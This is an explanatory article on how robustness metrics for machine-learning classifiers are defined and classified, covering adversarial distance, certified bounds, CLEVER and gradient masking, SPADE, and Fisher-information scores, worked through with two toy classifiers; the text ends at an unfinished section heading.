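# How robustness metrics for machine-learning models are classified

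## What a robustness metric measures, and the four families

A robustness metric is a number, or sometimes a curve, that describes how well a trained machine-learning model keeps working when its inputs change. The change may come from a person who wants the model to fail, or from bad weather, a worn camera or a hospital's new scanner. Ordinary test accuracy gives little information about this because test inputs usually resemble the training data. Much of the research follows from a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*) made Inception v3, a well-known image network, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

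Definitions of robustness tend to be broader than anything a test can check. A 2022 draft of the ISO/IEC quality standard for AI systems defines it as the degree to which a system keeps its level of performance "under any circumstances". Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that an earlier draft standard used "ability" instead of "degree", which at least implies a quantity. To make robustness testable, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, add a stated domain of changes and a tolerance for how much performance may drop within it. The tolerance depends on the application, since a drop that is acceptable in a spam filter may be far too large in a tool that supports clinical decisions.

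Researchers have specified these two conditions in many ways, and the resulting metrics do not all measure the same thing. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, sorts them into four families: model-based, test-data-based, perturbation-distance-based and hybrid. Telling the families apart requires a few basic definitions.

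### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score and then turn it into a label. With two labels, +1 and −1, a single score f(x) is enough, and the label is its sign. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero, and the label changes from one side of it to the other. With more labels, the model computes a score for each and picks the highest, and the boundary lies where the two highest scores tie.

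In this example, two classifiers label points (u, v) in the plane by the sign of a score. Classifier A's score is 5u and classifier B's is v, so A's boundary is the vertical line u = 0 and B's is the horizontal line v = 0. The factor of 5 does not change A's labels, but it makes A's scores larger, which matters for any metric that depends on scores. The test set has five points. Three have the true label +1: (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3). Two have the true label −1: (−0.4, −0.3) and (−1.0, −0.3).

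A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x to give the new input x + δ. Deciding whether a perturbation is small requires a measure of its size, and most of the literature uses one of three norms. An example is the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4), whose entries could be the changes in brightness of three pixels.

- The L0 norm counts the coordinates that change. Here it is 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling the perturbation does not double the count.)
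- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm, read "L-infinity", is the largest change to any one coordinate. Here it is 0.4.

The choice of distance measure can change which of two perturbations is smaller. The perturbation (0, 0, 0.6) is smaller than the first one in L0, where its size is 1, but larger in L2 and L∞, where its size is 0.6. Carlini and Wagner use all three but take no position on which is best, and they note that none matches human perception of similarity perfectly.

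The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation that an evaluation allows, and it is meaningful only when the norm is given. In a handwritten-digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets each of the 784 pixels change by up to 0.1, and changing all of them by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 2.8. Some limit is necessary because an attacker could otherwise replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that a change within the budget should leave the true label as it was, so a new label from the model is an error.

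That assumption suits images better than some other data. In malware detection, the size of a change hardly matters as long as the altered program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but their defence of them seems reasonable. They argue that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although one that withstands them might not resist realistic attacks.

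### Attack, corruption and shift

An adversarial perturbation is chosen to cause an error in a particular model, usually on a particular input. Random corruption, such as noise, blur or snow on the lens, occurs regardless of the model's weaknesses. Distribution shift is a change in the whole population of inputs between training and use. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a model trained on traffic signs photographed in a region where it rarely snows, then used on the same signs in heavy snow. Other shifts come from changes in a hospital's patients or imaging devices.

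These categories overlap. Whiting out part of a sign to imitate snow, for example, is a corruption used to simulate a shift, and Ben Braiek and Khomh treat both as non-adversarial robustness. Measurement differs, however, because an evaluator can compare a corrupted image with its clean original and often measure the distance between them. A photograph from a new hospital has no original, and therefore no δ or budget in the sense above, so the evaluator can only compare accuracy on the old data with accuracy on the new.

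*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) also gives different formulas for robustness to corruption and to attack. Corruption robustness is an average, E over c of P(f(c(x)) = y), where P is the probability that the classifier f still returns the true label y after corruption c is applied to the input x. The average weights each corruption by roughly its real-world frequency. Adversarial robustness is a minimum, min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y), where b is a small limit on the size of the perturbation δ. Read literally, this second formula applies the same δ to every input. The usual version is stricter because it lets the attacker choose a new δ for each input, which can lower accuracy but not raise it.

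An average is easy to estimate by taking the mean of a few hundred or a few thousand random samples. A minimum is much harder to estimate, because the samples may all miss it. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any difference between the two, but an adversary who searches for the failure may find it immediately.

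Random noise and deliberate attacks of the same size can have different effects even in two dimensions. If classifier A is given the point (0.2, 0.3) and an L2 change of length 0.25 is allowed, an attacker can always cause an error by moving the point straight left across the line u = 0. A change of the same length in a random direction crosses that line only about one time in five. In an image with hundreds of coordinates, the share of random directions that point closely enough towards the boundary is practically zero, so a model can make almost no errors under noise of a given size and still fail under an attack of the same size.

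### The distance to the nearest error

Most of the metrics are based on the minimum adversarial distance, ρ(x), which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the input x. If the model already misclassifies x, ρ(x) is zero. The symbol comes from *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), which calls the quantity pointwise robustness. It is also called "minimum adversarial distortion".

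When the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the L2 distance has an exact formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary as −f(x)w/‖w‖², a step perpendicular to the boundary with length |f(x)|/‖w‖. For classifier A, w is (5, 0). At (0.2, 0.3) the score is 1.0, so the step is (−0.2, 0) and its length is 1.0/5 = 0.2. The factor of 5 cancels, as it should, because it doesn't move the boundary. A point exactly on the boundary has a score of zero, which is neither positive nor negative, and counts as an error in the table.

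| Point | True label | A's score | ρ for A | B's score | ρ for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | +1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | +1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | +1 | −0.5 | 0 (already wrong) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (−0.4, −0.3) | −1 | −2.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| (−1.0, −0.3) | −1 | −5.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The third row depends on a convention that varies between papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the smallest change that alters the model's label, whether or not that label was right. By that rule, A would get a distance of 0.1, even though the move to (−0.1, 0.3) corrects the model's mistake. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs a change of zero on the other 20% of inputs. By that reasoning, A's distance would be zero, because the model already misclassifies it.

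Because both boundaries run parallel to an axis, the distances in the table are the same in L∞ as in L2. In L0, however, every correctly classified point has distance 1, because changing one coordinate is always enough to cross either boundary. The L0 distance therefore doesn't distinguish points near a boundary from points far from it.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly, which is 80% for A and 100% for B. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, or equivalently the share with ρ(x) greater than ε. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after one particular attack. The attack may miss perturbations that cause errors, so adversarial accuracy is at least as high as robust accuracy and may be much higher.

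### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

ρ(x) takes one line of arithmetic to compute for a straight boundary, but is usually infeasible to compute for a neural network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. This means no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Reluplex, an early exact verification program, could take a few hours to check a single input of a network with 300 hidden neurons. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of about ln n of the true L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), where n is the number of neurons. *Improving Certified Robustness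 via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes verifiers as either approximating the answer or using more computation to get a complete one.

Evaluators usually work with bounds on ρ(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. An attack searches for a perturbation that causes an error. If it finds one of size d, then ρ(x) ≤ d, though this upper bound may be loose. If the attack finds nothing, it gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. A lower bound requires a proof, usually called a certificate, that no perturbation of size r or less causes an error, which means ρ(x) > r.

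Classifier A at (0.2, 0.3), where the true distance is known to be 0.2, illustrates both an upper and a lower bound. A weak attack that moves the point down and to the left in equal steps reaches the boundary after the change (−0.2, −0.2), which has length 0.28, so ρ ≤ 0.28. For the lower bound, suppose we can prove only that A's score never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, when the true rate is 5. The score starts at 1.0 and cannot fall to zero within a distance of 1.0/10, so ρ ≥ 0.1. Both bounds are correct but loose. A better attack would lower the upper bound and a sharper proof would raise the lower bound, but neither can pass 0.2.

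One can sometimes tell that an attack's perturbation is too large without knowing the size of the smallest one. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses the fact that the smallest L2 perturbation must end on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle. The diagonal move above fails this test. The perturbations that the DeepFool attack produces on real networks also fail it, so they are not necessarily minimal either.

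How loose the bounds are in practice depends a great deal on the method. In the DeepFool experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average distance, relative to the size of the image, for a small digit-recognition network. Their attack gave 0.2, while the fast gradient sign method, an older one-step attack, gave 1.0. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, since the one-step attack used a single step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Still, a reader who saw only the 1.0 would have thought the network five times as robust.

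Stronger attacks come much closer to the true distance to the nearest error. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to narrow the range in which that distance could lie. The upper limit started at the distance of an error found by a strong attack, and the lower limit started at zero. Reluplex then checked distances in between. Each check either found a nearer error, which reduced the upper limit, or proved that none existed within that distance, which raised the lower limit. The search stopped when the limits were within 0.001 of each other.

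They ran 90 such searches in the L∞ norm for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and 38 finished. In those 38, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038. These averages are reassuringly close, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's best result, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. The finished searches also look like the easier ones, since the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063. And each search targeted one particular wrong label, whereas ρ(x) is the smallest distance over all wrong labels.

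Lower bounds have been looser, at least for networks that were not trained to be certified. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares the two kinds of bound on ten images of digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the upper bounds from a strong attack were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds. For networks trained with the same kind of proof, the ratio was below 1.5. A wide gap could mean that the attack missed nearby errors or that the proof was too conservative, and the gap alone does not show which.

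An upper bound guarantees that at least one error lies at or within that distance. It implies nothing about other perturbations, near or far. The survey by Wang and colleagues incorrectly describes it as a radius beyond which every perturbation causes an error. Moving (0.2, 0.3) ten units to the right, for example, is a very large perturbation, yet A still labels the point correctly.

The same care applies when the inputs are not images. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) applies the distance idea to language models that write code. The procedure sorts altered versions of a task by their distance from the original and records the first version on which the model fails and the last success before it. The distance to the first failure is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, but the last success does not give a lower bound, because a version that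 was never generated might be closer to the original than the last success and still make the model fail.

### The four families

It is not obvious which of the two small classifiers, A or B, is more robust, even though every distance to the decision boundary is known exactly. A misclassifies one of the five points without any perturbation, and another of its points lies closer to the boundary than any of B's. The other three points are farther from A's boundary than from B's, one of them more than three times as far. B classifies all five clean points correctly, but a change of 0.3 in the right direction is enough to make it misclassify any of them. The difficulty lies in deciding how to turn the five distances, or some other facts about the classifiers, into one number, not in weak attacks or loose proofs.

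McCoppin and colleagues divide robustness metrics into four broad families, though others divide them differently. A model-based metric uses the model's gradients (the rates at which its scores change as the input changes), other properties or internal representations. Test data may help in computing the gradients, but the metric does not count correct answers. It gives a property of the model, such as a limit on how fast its scores can change, or a radius within which a proof rules out errors. A test-data-based metric compares the model's labels for perturbed test inputs with the true labels. It gives the share of correct answers at a stated budget, or a curve of such shares as the budget grows. A perturbation-distance-based metric uses a search that enlarges the perturbation of a test input until the model's label changes. It gives the distance at which that happens, usually averaged over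 the test set, and a larger distance means a more robust model. A hybrid metric combines the model's accuracy at many budgets, often with a minimum acceptable accuracy, into a single number that depends both on how accurate the model stays and on how large a perturbation it tolerates.

McCoppin and colleagues also call the model-based metrics "white box" and the test-data-based metrics "black box". The field already used these terms for attacks, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The final calculation of a white-box metric needs the model's internals, while that of a black-box metric needs only the model's outputs. For attacks, the terms describe what the attacker knows. In the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, a white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, and a black-box attacker has none, but may be able to query the model and see its outputs.

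Adversarial accuracy is a black-box metric that is often computed with a white-box attack. The metric is black-box because its last step only counts correct labels. The perturbed inputs, however, often come from projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along the model's gradient and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box access has become the most common setting for evaluating robustness because it permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. Conversely, SPADE does not use the model's gradients, although McCoppin and colleagues place it in the model-based family because it approximates a property of the model.

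An evaluator who can reach a model only through a web interface can still compute adversarial accuracy, since the metric needs only labels, but has to generate the perturbed inputs with a black-box attack. These attacks usually find fewer errors than attacks that use the model's weights, or find them at larger distances, so the model tends to look more robust. Two values of adversarial accuracy are comparable only if the evaluators used the same norm and budget and attacks of similar strength.

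## Metrics computed from the model's own properties

If a model's scores change slowly as its input changes, only a fairly large change to the input will switch the label. Most model-based metrics are meant to measure some version of this property, usually from the model's gradients. The metric with the clearest justification converts the scores' rate of change into a distance.

### Margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

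Suppose a model gives the input x the label c. For any other label j, the margin g(x) is the score of c minus the score of j. Classifiers A and B have only one score each, so their margin is the size of that score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two inputs x and y.

Setting y = x + δ and rearranging gives g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖. The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L, and until then label j cannot overtake label c. If the model classifies x correctly, it follows that

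ρ(x) ≥ g(x)/L.

When there are several rival labels, each has its own margin and constant L, and the bound is the smallest ratio of margin to constant. For a smooth model, L is the largest norm of the margin's gradient. The norm used for the gradient depends on the norm used for the perturbation. For L2 perturbations it is the L2 norm, and for L∞ perturbations it is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, because an L∞ attacker can change every coordinate at once.

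The bound is exact for classifiers A and B because their gradients are constant, so a step directly against the gradient reduces the margin at the full rate L. A's gradient is (5, 0) everywhere, so its L is 5. B's gradient has length 1, so its L is 1. Dividing the margin by L gives the true distance to the decision boundary at every correctly classified point. For A at (0.2, 0.3), this distance is 1.0/5 = 0.2.

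The bound becomes loose when the slope varies. Suppose A's score rose by 20 per unit of u, instead of 5, wherever u is above 0.3. No label would change, and (0.2, 0.3) would still be 0.2 from the boundary. But L would be 20, and the bound at that point would drop to 1.0/20 = 0.05 because of a steep region on the side of the point away from the boundary.

One remedy is to let L be the largest slope within some radius R of x. The bound is then the smaller of g(x)/L and R, since nothing is known about the model beyond R. In the example, a radius of 0.1 stops short of the steep stretch and gives a bound of 0.1. Any larger radius includes that stretch and gives a bound of 0.05. The best bound is therefore 0.1, which is half the true distance.

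For deep networks, the simplest global bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is often far too large to be useful. A proven upper bound on the local slope would give a certificate (covered in a later section), but CLEVER estimates this bound instead of proving it.

### How CLEVER estimates the slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a score that did not depend on any attack. Adversarial training, which retrains a network on adversarial examples with corrected labels, can make it resist the attack used in training and leave it open to others, so a score based on that attack would be misleading. But an exhaustive search for the steepest slope near an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 input values, is out of the question. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses random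 samples. For an input x, its predicted label c and a rival label j, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around x. The experiments used R = 5.
2. Compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each point, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted position of that end is the estimate of L.
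5. Divide the margin at x by the estimate. If the result is greater than R, report R.

To cover every wrong label, the evaluator repeats the procedure for each one and takes the smallest score.

The fourth step relies on a theorem: if the maximum of a growing number of independent samples, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Gradient norms within the ball have an upper bound, so Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family. Fitting this distribution lets them estimate a bound higher than any gradient norm they sampled. In their goodness-of-fit tests, the reverse Weibull distribution was acceptable for at least 93% of the images on every network, and for nearly all of them on most networks.

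For classifier A, every sampled gradient has norm 5, so no extrapolation is needed and the score at (0.2, 0.3) is 0.2, which is correct. The score is slow to compute for a large network. One batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on a single graphics card, so 500 batches would take more than an hour for one image and one rival label. In the paper's experiments, 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

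The result is an estimate because the inequality requires the true largest slope, L, which is only estimated. When the steepest region is small, the estimate of L can be too low, which makes the score too high and possibly greater than ρ(x). Weng and colleagues show that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, each with a probability proportional to the volume of the region where it occurs. All 512,000 samples would therefore almost certainly miss a steep region that fills a billionth of the ball, and a good fit to the 500 maxima would not reveal this.

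In the paper's own experiments, the score was sometimes too high because it exceeded the upper bound found by an attack. For Inception-v3, the L2 score was larger than the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, though the paper describes the difference as fairly small. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet the share was at most 4%, and in the L∞ norm it was zero for all three networks.

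The average L2 score was also too high in five of the 33 combinations of 11 networks and three kinds of target label, exceeding the attack's average distance. The clearest case was a digit classifier with "bounded ReLU" units, whose average score was 3.31 when the attack's average distance was only 2.35. A bounded ReLU is flat above its cap as well as below zero, so unusually flat gradients may partly explain the high score.

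CLEVER scores can also rank networks differently from the attack. With random target labels, CLEVER rated Inception-v3 the most robust of the three ImageNet networks and ResNet-50 the least, while the attack distances gave the opposite order. This is only weak evidence against CLEVER, because the attack distances differed by less than 10%.

### Gradient masking and the dispute over CLEVER

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are flat or misleading even though inputs the model misclassifies lie close by. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) presents an example in which gradient masking makes the CLEVER score almost meaningless.

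The robustness score depends only on the margin at x and the gradients at the sampled points. Suppose a new model rounds every input value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255 and then passes the result to a fragile classifier. Rounding this fine barely alters an image, so the new model makes nearly the same errors in nearly the same places as the original classifier. But its output is flat except at jumps, and a random point almost never lands exactly on a jump. The sampled gradients are therefore all zero, so the estimated slope is zero and the robustness score is as high as it can be.

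Classifier A shows the size of the effect. The value 0.2 is exactly 51/255, so the score at (0.2, 0.3) is still 1.0 after rounding. The nearest error is still 0.2 away, at u = 0. With a sampled slope of zero and R = 5, CLEVER would return 5, which is 25 times the actual distance.

Goodfellow anticipates the objection that CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. He therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which has a finite slope, and makes the ramps so narrow that random samples are unlikely to land on them.

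This repair is mathematically valid, but it needs much narrower ramps than his illustration suggests. He draws ramps one fifth as wide as a step. In a 784-pixel image, about 157 pixels would then be on a ramp at any random point, each with a slope of 5. The overall gradient would usually be larger than before rounding, and CLEVER's score would go down. For 512,000 samples to miss every ramp, the ramps would have to take up far less than one 400-millionth of each step.

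His remaining arguments concern real computers, which store numbers with finite precision. Every function they compute therefore changes in tiny steps, so strictly speaking the theory behind CLEVER never applies. In practice, sigmoid units inside a network, which have an S-shaped response, can saturate until the computer rounds their gradients to zero. The user then gets an excellent score and no warning. He notes that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score is not a guarantee.

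Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), addressing three forms of masking separately. Some defences flatten the final step that turns scores into probabilities, but CLEVER uses the scores from before that step. Others flatten the model only very near each data point, and sampling over a wide ball is likely to reach beyond the flat area. For rounding and similar layers, they run the input through the layer as usual but compute the gradient as if the layer made no change. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, is reasonable when the layer's output is close to its input. They also point out that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know which layers they have added.

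They tested the technique on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with 100 images. One version of the network had an added layer that reduced the colours from 8 bits to 3, and another had a layer that compressed the pictures as JPEGs. Both operations mask gradients. The CLEVER scores were 19% to 28% lower than without the extra layer. They conclude that their results remove Goodfellow's concerns.

That conclusion is fair for the case they tested. For A with fine rounding, their technique restores the slope of 5 and the correct distance of 0.2. But Goodfellow had already accepted that users who know about a masking layer might get reasonable estimates by removing it, and his point about silent failure concerns users who do not know about the layer. Using the scores from before the final step does not help with saturated units deeper in the network, and the reply itself excludes cases where the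 gradient computation fails.

The corrected score is not a bound either, because its slope comes from a substitute model. If A's input is rounded up to the next whole number, the score at u = 0.2 becomes 5. The substitute slope is still 5, so the corrected CLEVER score is 1.0, although the nearest error is still only 0.2 away. Rounding this coarse breaks the assumption that the layer changes its input little, but CLEVER does not check it.

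CLEVER is therefore still usable as a rough indicator of robustness if the model's designer has checked for gradient masking, but a high score from an unfamiliar model is weak evidence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree and measuring it directly, without designing a special attack for each suspicious network. A reliable measure of masking would show when a high CLEVER score may be misleading. It would also help in interpreting the results of gradient-based attacks, since masking can make a model look more robust in those tests too.

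The reply also introduced a second version of CLEVER for smooth networks. It combines the slope at x, b, with an estimate, a, of the largest curvature nearby. The margin after a change of size r is at least g(x) − br − ar²/2, and the score is the value of r at which this bound reaches zero. On a small colour-image network, the second version gave higher scores than the first for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up label, but for 24% when the target was random. Like the first version, the second doesn't give a guarantee, because a also comes from random sampling.

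### SPADE: an approximate slope without gradients

*SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) avoids gradients, which can be misleading, and uses only a set of inputs and the model's outputs for them. It searches for pairs of inputs that are close together but have outputs that are far apart.

The method builds one graph of the inputs and another of the outputs, connecting each point to its k nearest neighbours. Every edge has the same weight, and k is large enough that each graph is connected. Distance within a graph is effective resistance, the electrical resistance between two points if every edge were a one-ohm resistor. If there is only one path between the points, this equals the number of edges on the path, and additional paths make it smaller. Dividing the distance between two points in the output graph by their distance in the input graph shows how much the model has stretched that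 distance.

Checking every pair would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues compute an upper bound on the largest stretch. Each graph has a Laplacian matrix, which lists each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal and has −1 wherever an edge joins two points and 0 elsewhere. If L_X and L_Y are the Laplacians of the input and output graphs, the SPADE score is the largest eigenvalue of L_Y⁺L_X, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse for matrices that have no ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues prove that the score is at least as large as the greatest stretch and, when distance is measured by resistance, the best Lipschitz constant. A higher score means a less robust model, and they report lower scores for more robust models.

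A SPADE score limits only how much the resistance distance between data points stretches from one graph to the other, not how fast the model's scores change as a pixel changes. Dividing a margin by the SPADE score therefore does not give a distance. An adversarial example may also lie in a direction in which the data set has no points.

The five test points are too few for a serious use of SPADE, but they show what it ignores. With two neighbours per point, A's inputs form two triangles that share the point (−0.1, 0.3). Its outputs form the same triangles, apart from a tie that does not affect the result, so the score is 1, the value for no distortion. B's outputs take only two values, 0.3 and −0.3, so several neighbours are tied, and the score can be 1 or 3 depending on how the ties are broken. Exact ties are rare in large networks, but graphs with equal edge weights always record which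 points are neighbours without recording how far apart they are.

### Measurements inside the network

Another group of metrics uses the outputs of the network's internal units. A perturbation that changes the final label must first change some of these outputs, so their stability under perturbation suggests that the model is robust.

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines a neuron's sensitivity as the average absolute change in its output between a clean input and an adversarial version of it. The paper reports lower sensitivities in adversarially trained networks. The measured sensitivity depends on the attack used to produce the adversarial inputs, a dependence CLEVER was meant to avoid.

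*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) uses the same name for a different quantity, the smallest change to a single neuron's output that makes the network misclassify the input. Computing it requires no adversarial inputs. A larger value means a less sensitive neuron, whereas under the other definition it means a more sensitive one. The change is made directly to the neuron, so there may be no small change to the input that would produce it.

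In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) use random noise instead of an attack. They add a small amount of it to an input and measure how much the outputs of chosen neurons change. This measure, the neuron coverage change rate, is lower for a more robust network. They compared an ordinarily trained network with two adversarially trained ones on handwritten digits and on the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10. The ordinary network had clearly higher rates on both data sets. Under a projected gradient descent attack, its accuracy was 0% on both, compared with about 94% for the other two on digits and 47% on CIFAR-10.

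This easy test shows that NCCR can distinguish a network with no resistance from networks with a good deal. But the two trained networks were nearly equal in robustness, so the slight difference in their NCCR is little evidence of whether the measure can make finer comparisons. Values also varied so much between images that, on some images, the ordinary network's values were as low as those typical of the robust networks. Random noise measures an average over directions, which can be small even when one direction is dangerous.

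*RDI* (2025) does not perturb the inputs at all. Its Robustness Difference Index groups the clean test inputs by the label the model predicts, using features from near the end of the network. IntraD is the average distance from a point's features to the centre of its group, and InterD is the average distance from the group centres to their common centre. The index is

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

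The metric ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and well separated. The paper reports that it correlates strongly with attack success rates across image classifiers with several architectures, and that computing it takes about one thirtieth as long as running a projected gradient descent attack.

With each classifier's score as its only feature, A gets 0.41. B gets the maximum of 1, because all the points in each of its groups have identical scores. But B would still get 1 if its test points were at v = 0.001 and v = −0.001, where a change of 0.001 is enough to cause an error. The index doesn't use distances between inputs, so its correlation with attack success must come from a tendency of the trained networks in the study. A network trained in some other way might not have that tendency.

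### The Fisher-information metric

A more recent proposal again uses gradients, but weights them by the model's confidence. Fisher information measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to something it depends on. Statisticians usually apply it to a model's parameters, but *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the input.

Let pₖ be the probability that the model assigns to label k at input x. The Fisher information matrix is

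F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ,

where the gradients are with respect to x. For a small perturbation δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, is approximately ½ δᵀF(x)δ. The most damaging small perturbation of a given length therefore points along the matrix's leading eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, also called the spectral norm ‖F(x)‖, measures how strongly the probabilities respond in that direction.

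This gives two scores for a data set, the average of ‖F(x)‖, where lower is better, and the average of 1/‖F(x)‖, where higher is better. The matrix for an image would be enormous, but its rank is at most the number of labels, so a much smaller matrix with one row per label gives the same eigenvalue.

They also derive an upper limit on ‖F(x)‖ from the slope of the scores. In their appendix, the limit is 2 max pₖ(1 − pₖ)‖J‖², where J is the matrix of the scores' gradients. The main text omits the factor of 2, which makes the statement false. For example, classifier A, written as a model with the two scores 2.5u and −2.5u, has a Fisher norm of 4.9 at u = 0.2, but the limit in the main text would be 2.5.

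From this limit they derive a robustness ranking of four image networks, using each network's architecture and number of layers but not the sizes of its trained weights. The predicted order, from least to most robust, is DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They then measured all four on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Below, CW stands for this attack and PGD for projected gradient descent.

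| Network | Predicted place | Average Fisher norm | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 1st | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| ResNet18 | 2nd | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| VGG16 | 3rd | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 4th | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% | 94.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call the prediction largely consistent with the measurements. It correctly placed DenseNet121 last, but VGG16, which it placed third, came first on every measure. In a second set of CIFAR-10 results in the same paper, VGG16 came last on the reciprocal score, at 1.04. The trained weights evidently matter too much for a ranking of architectures to mean much.

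The two Fisher scores also rank ViT-B-16 and ResNet18 differently. ViT-B-16 is more robust according to the average norm, but less robust according to the average reciprocal and both attacks. An average of reciprocals can depend almost entirely on a few inputs with a norm near zero, which would explain VGG16's value of nearly 98,000.

The paper reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 (0.82 to 0.95 for ranks) between the reciprocal score and a Lipschitz measure, compared image by image. A strong correlation is expected, because the paper approximates the Lipschitz constant by the gradient at x and builds the Fisher matrix from the same gradients. These figures do not measure how the score correlates with the success of attacks. The column labelled "CLEVER" in the results may also confuse readers, since it contains a gradient norm, for which higher is worse, and not the distance that CLEVER estimates.

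A before-and-after comparison is more informative. Adversarial training of a ResNet18 with Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the average Fisher norm by 66% and that attack's success rate by 68%. But projected gradient descent still succeeded 87% of the time, only 13% less than before. The paper discounts the second result because training and testing used different attacks. That result is more relevant for a metric that is supposed to be independent of attacks, and the metric improved far more than resistance to the new attack did.

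For models whose gradients are unavailable, a version of the metric estimates them from small differences in the output probabilities. It gave 0.0056 on a set of medical images, where the gradient-based version gave 5.95, and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, where the gradient-based version gave 0.73. Both versions rank the two data sets in the same order, but their values differ by factors of about 1,000 and 200. On ResNet18, the gradient-based version also took about three times as long as the projected gradient descent attack. The paper presents the metric as a diagnostic aid to use alongside attacks, which is more defensible than claiming it can replace them.

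### Multiplying the scores by ten

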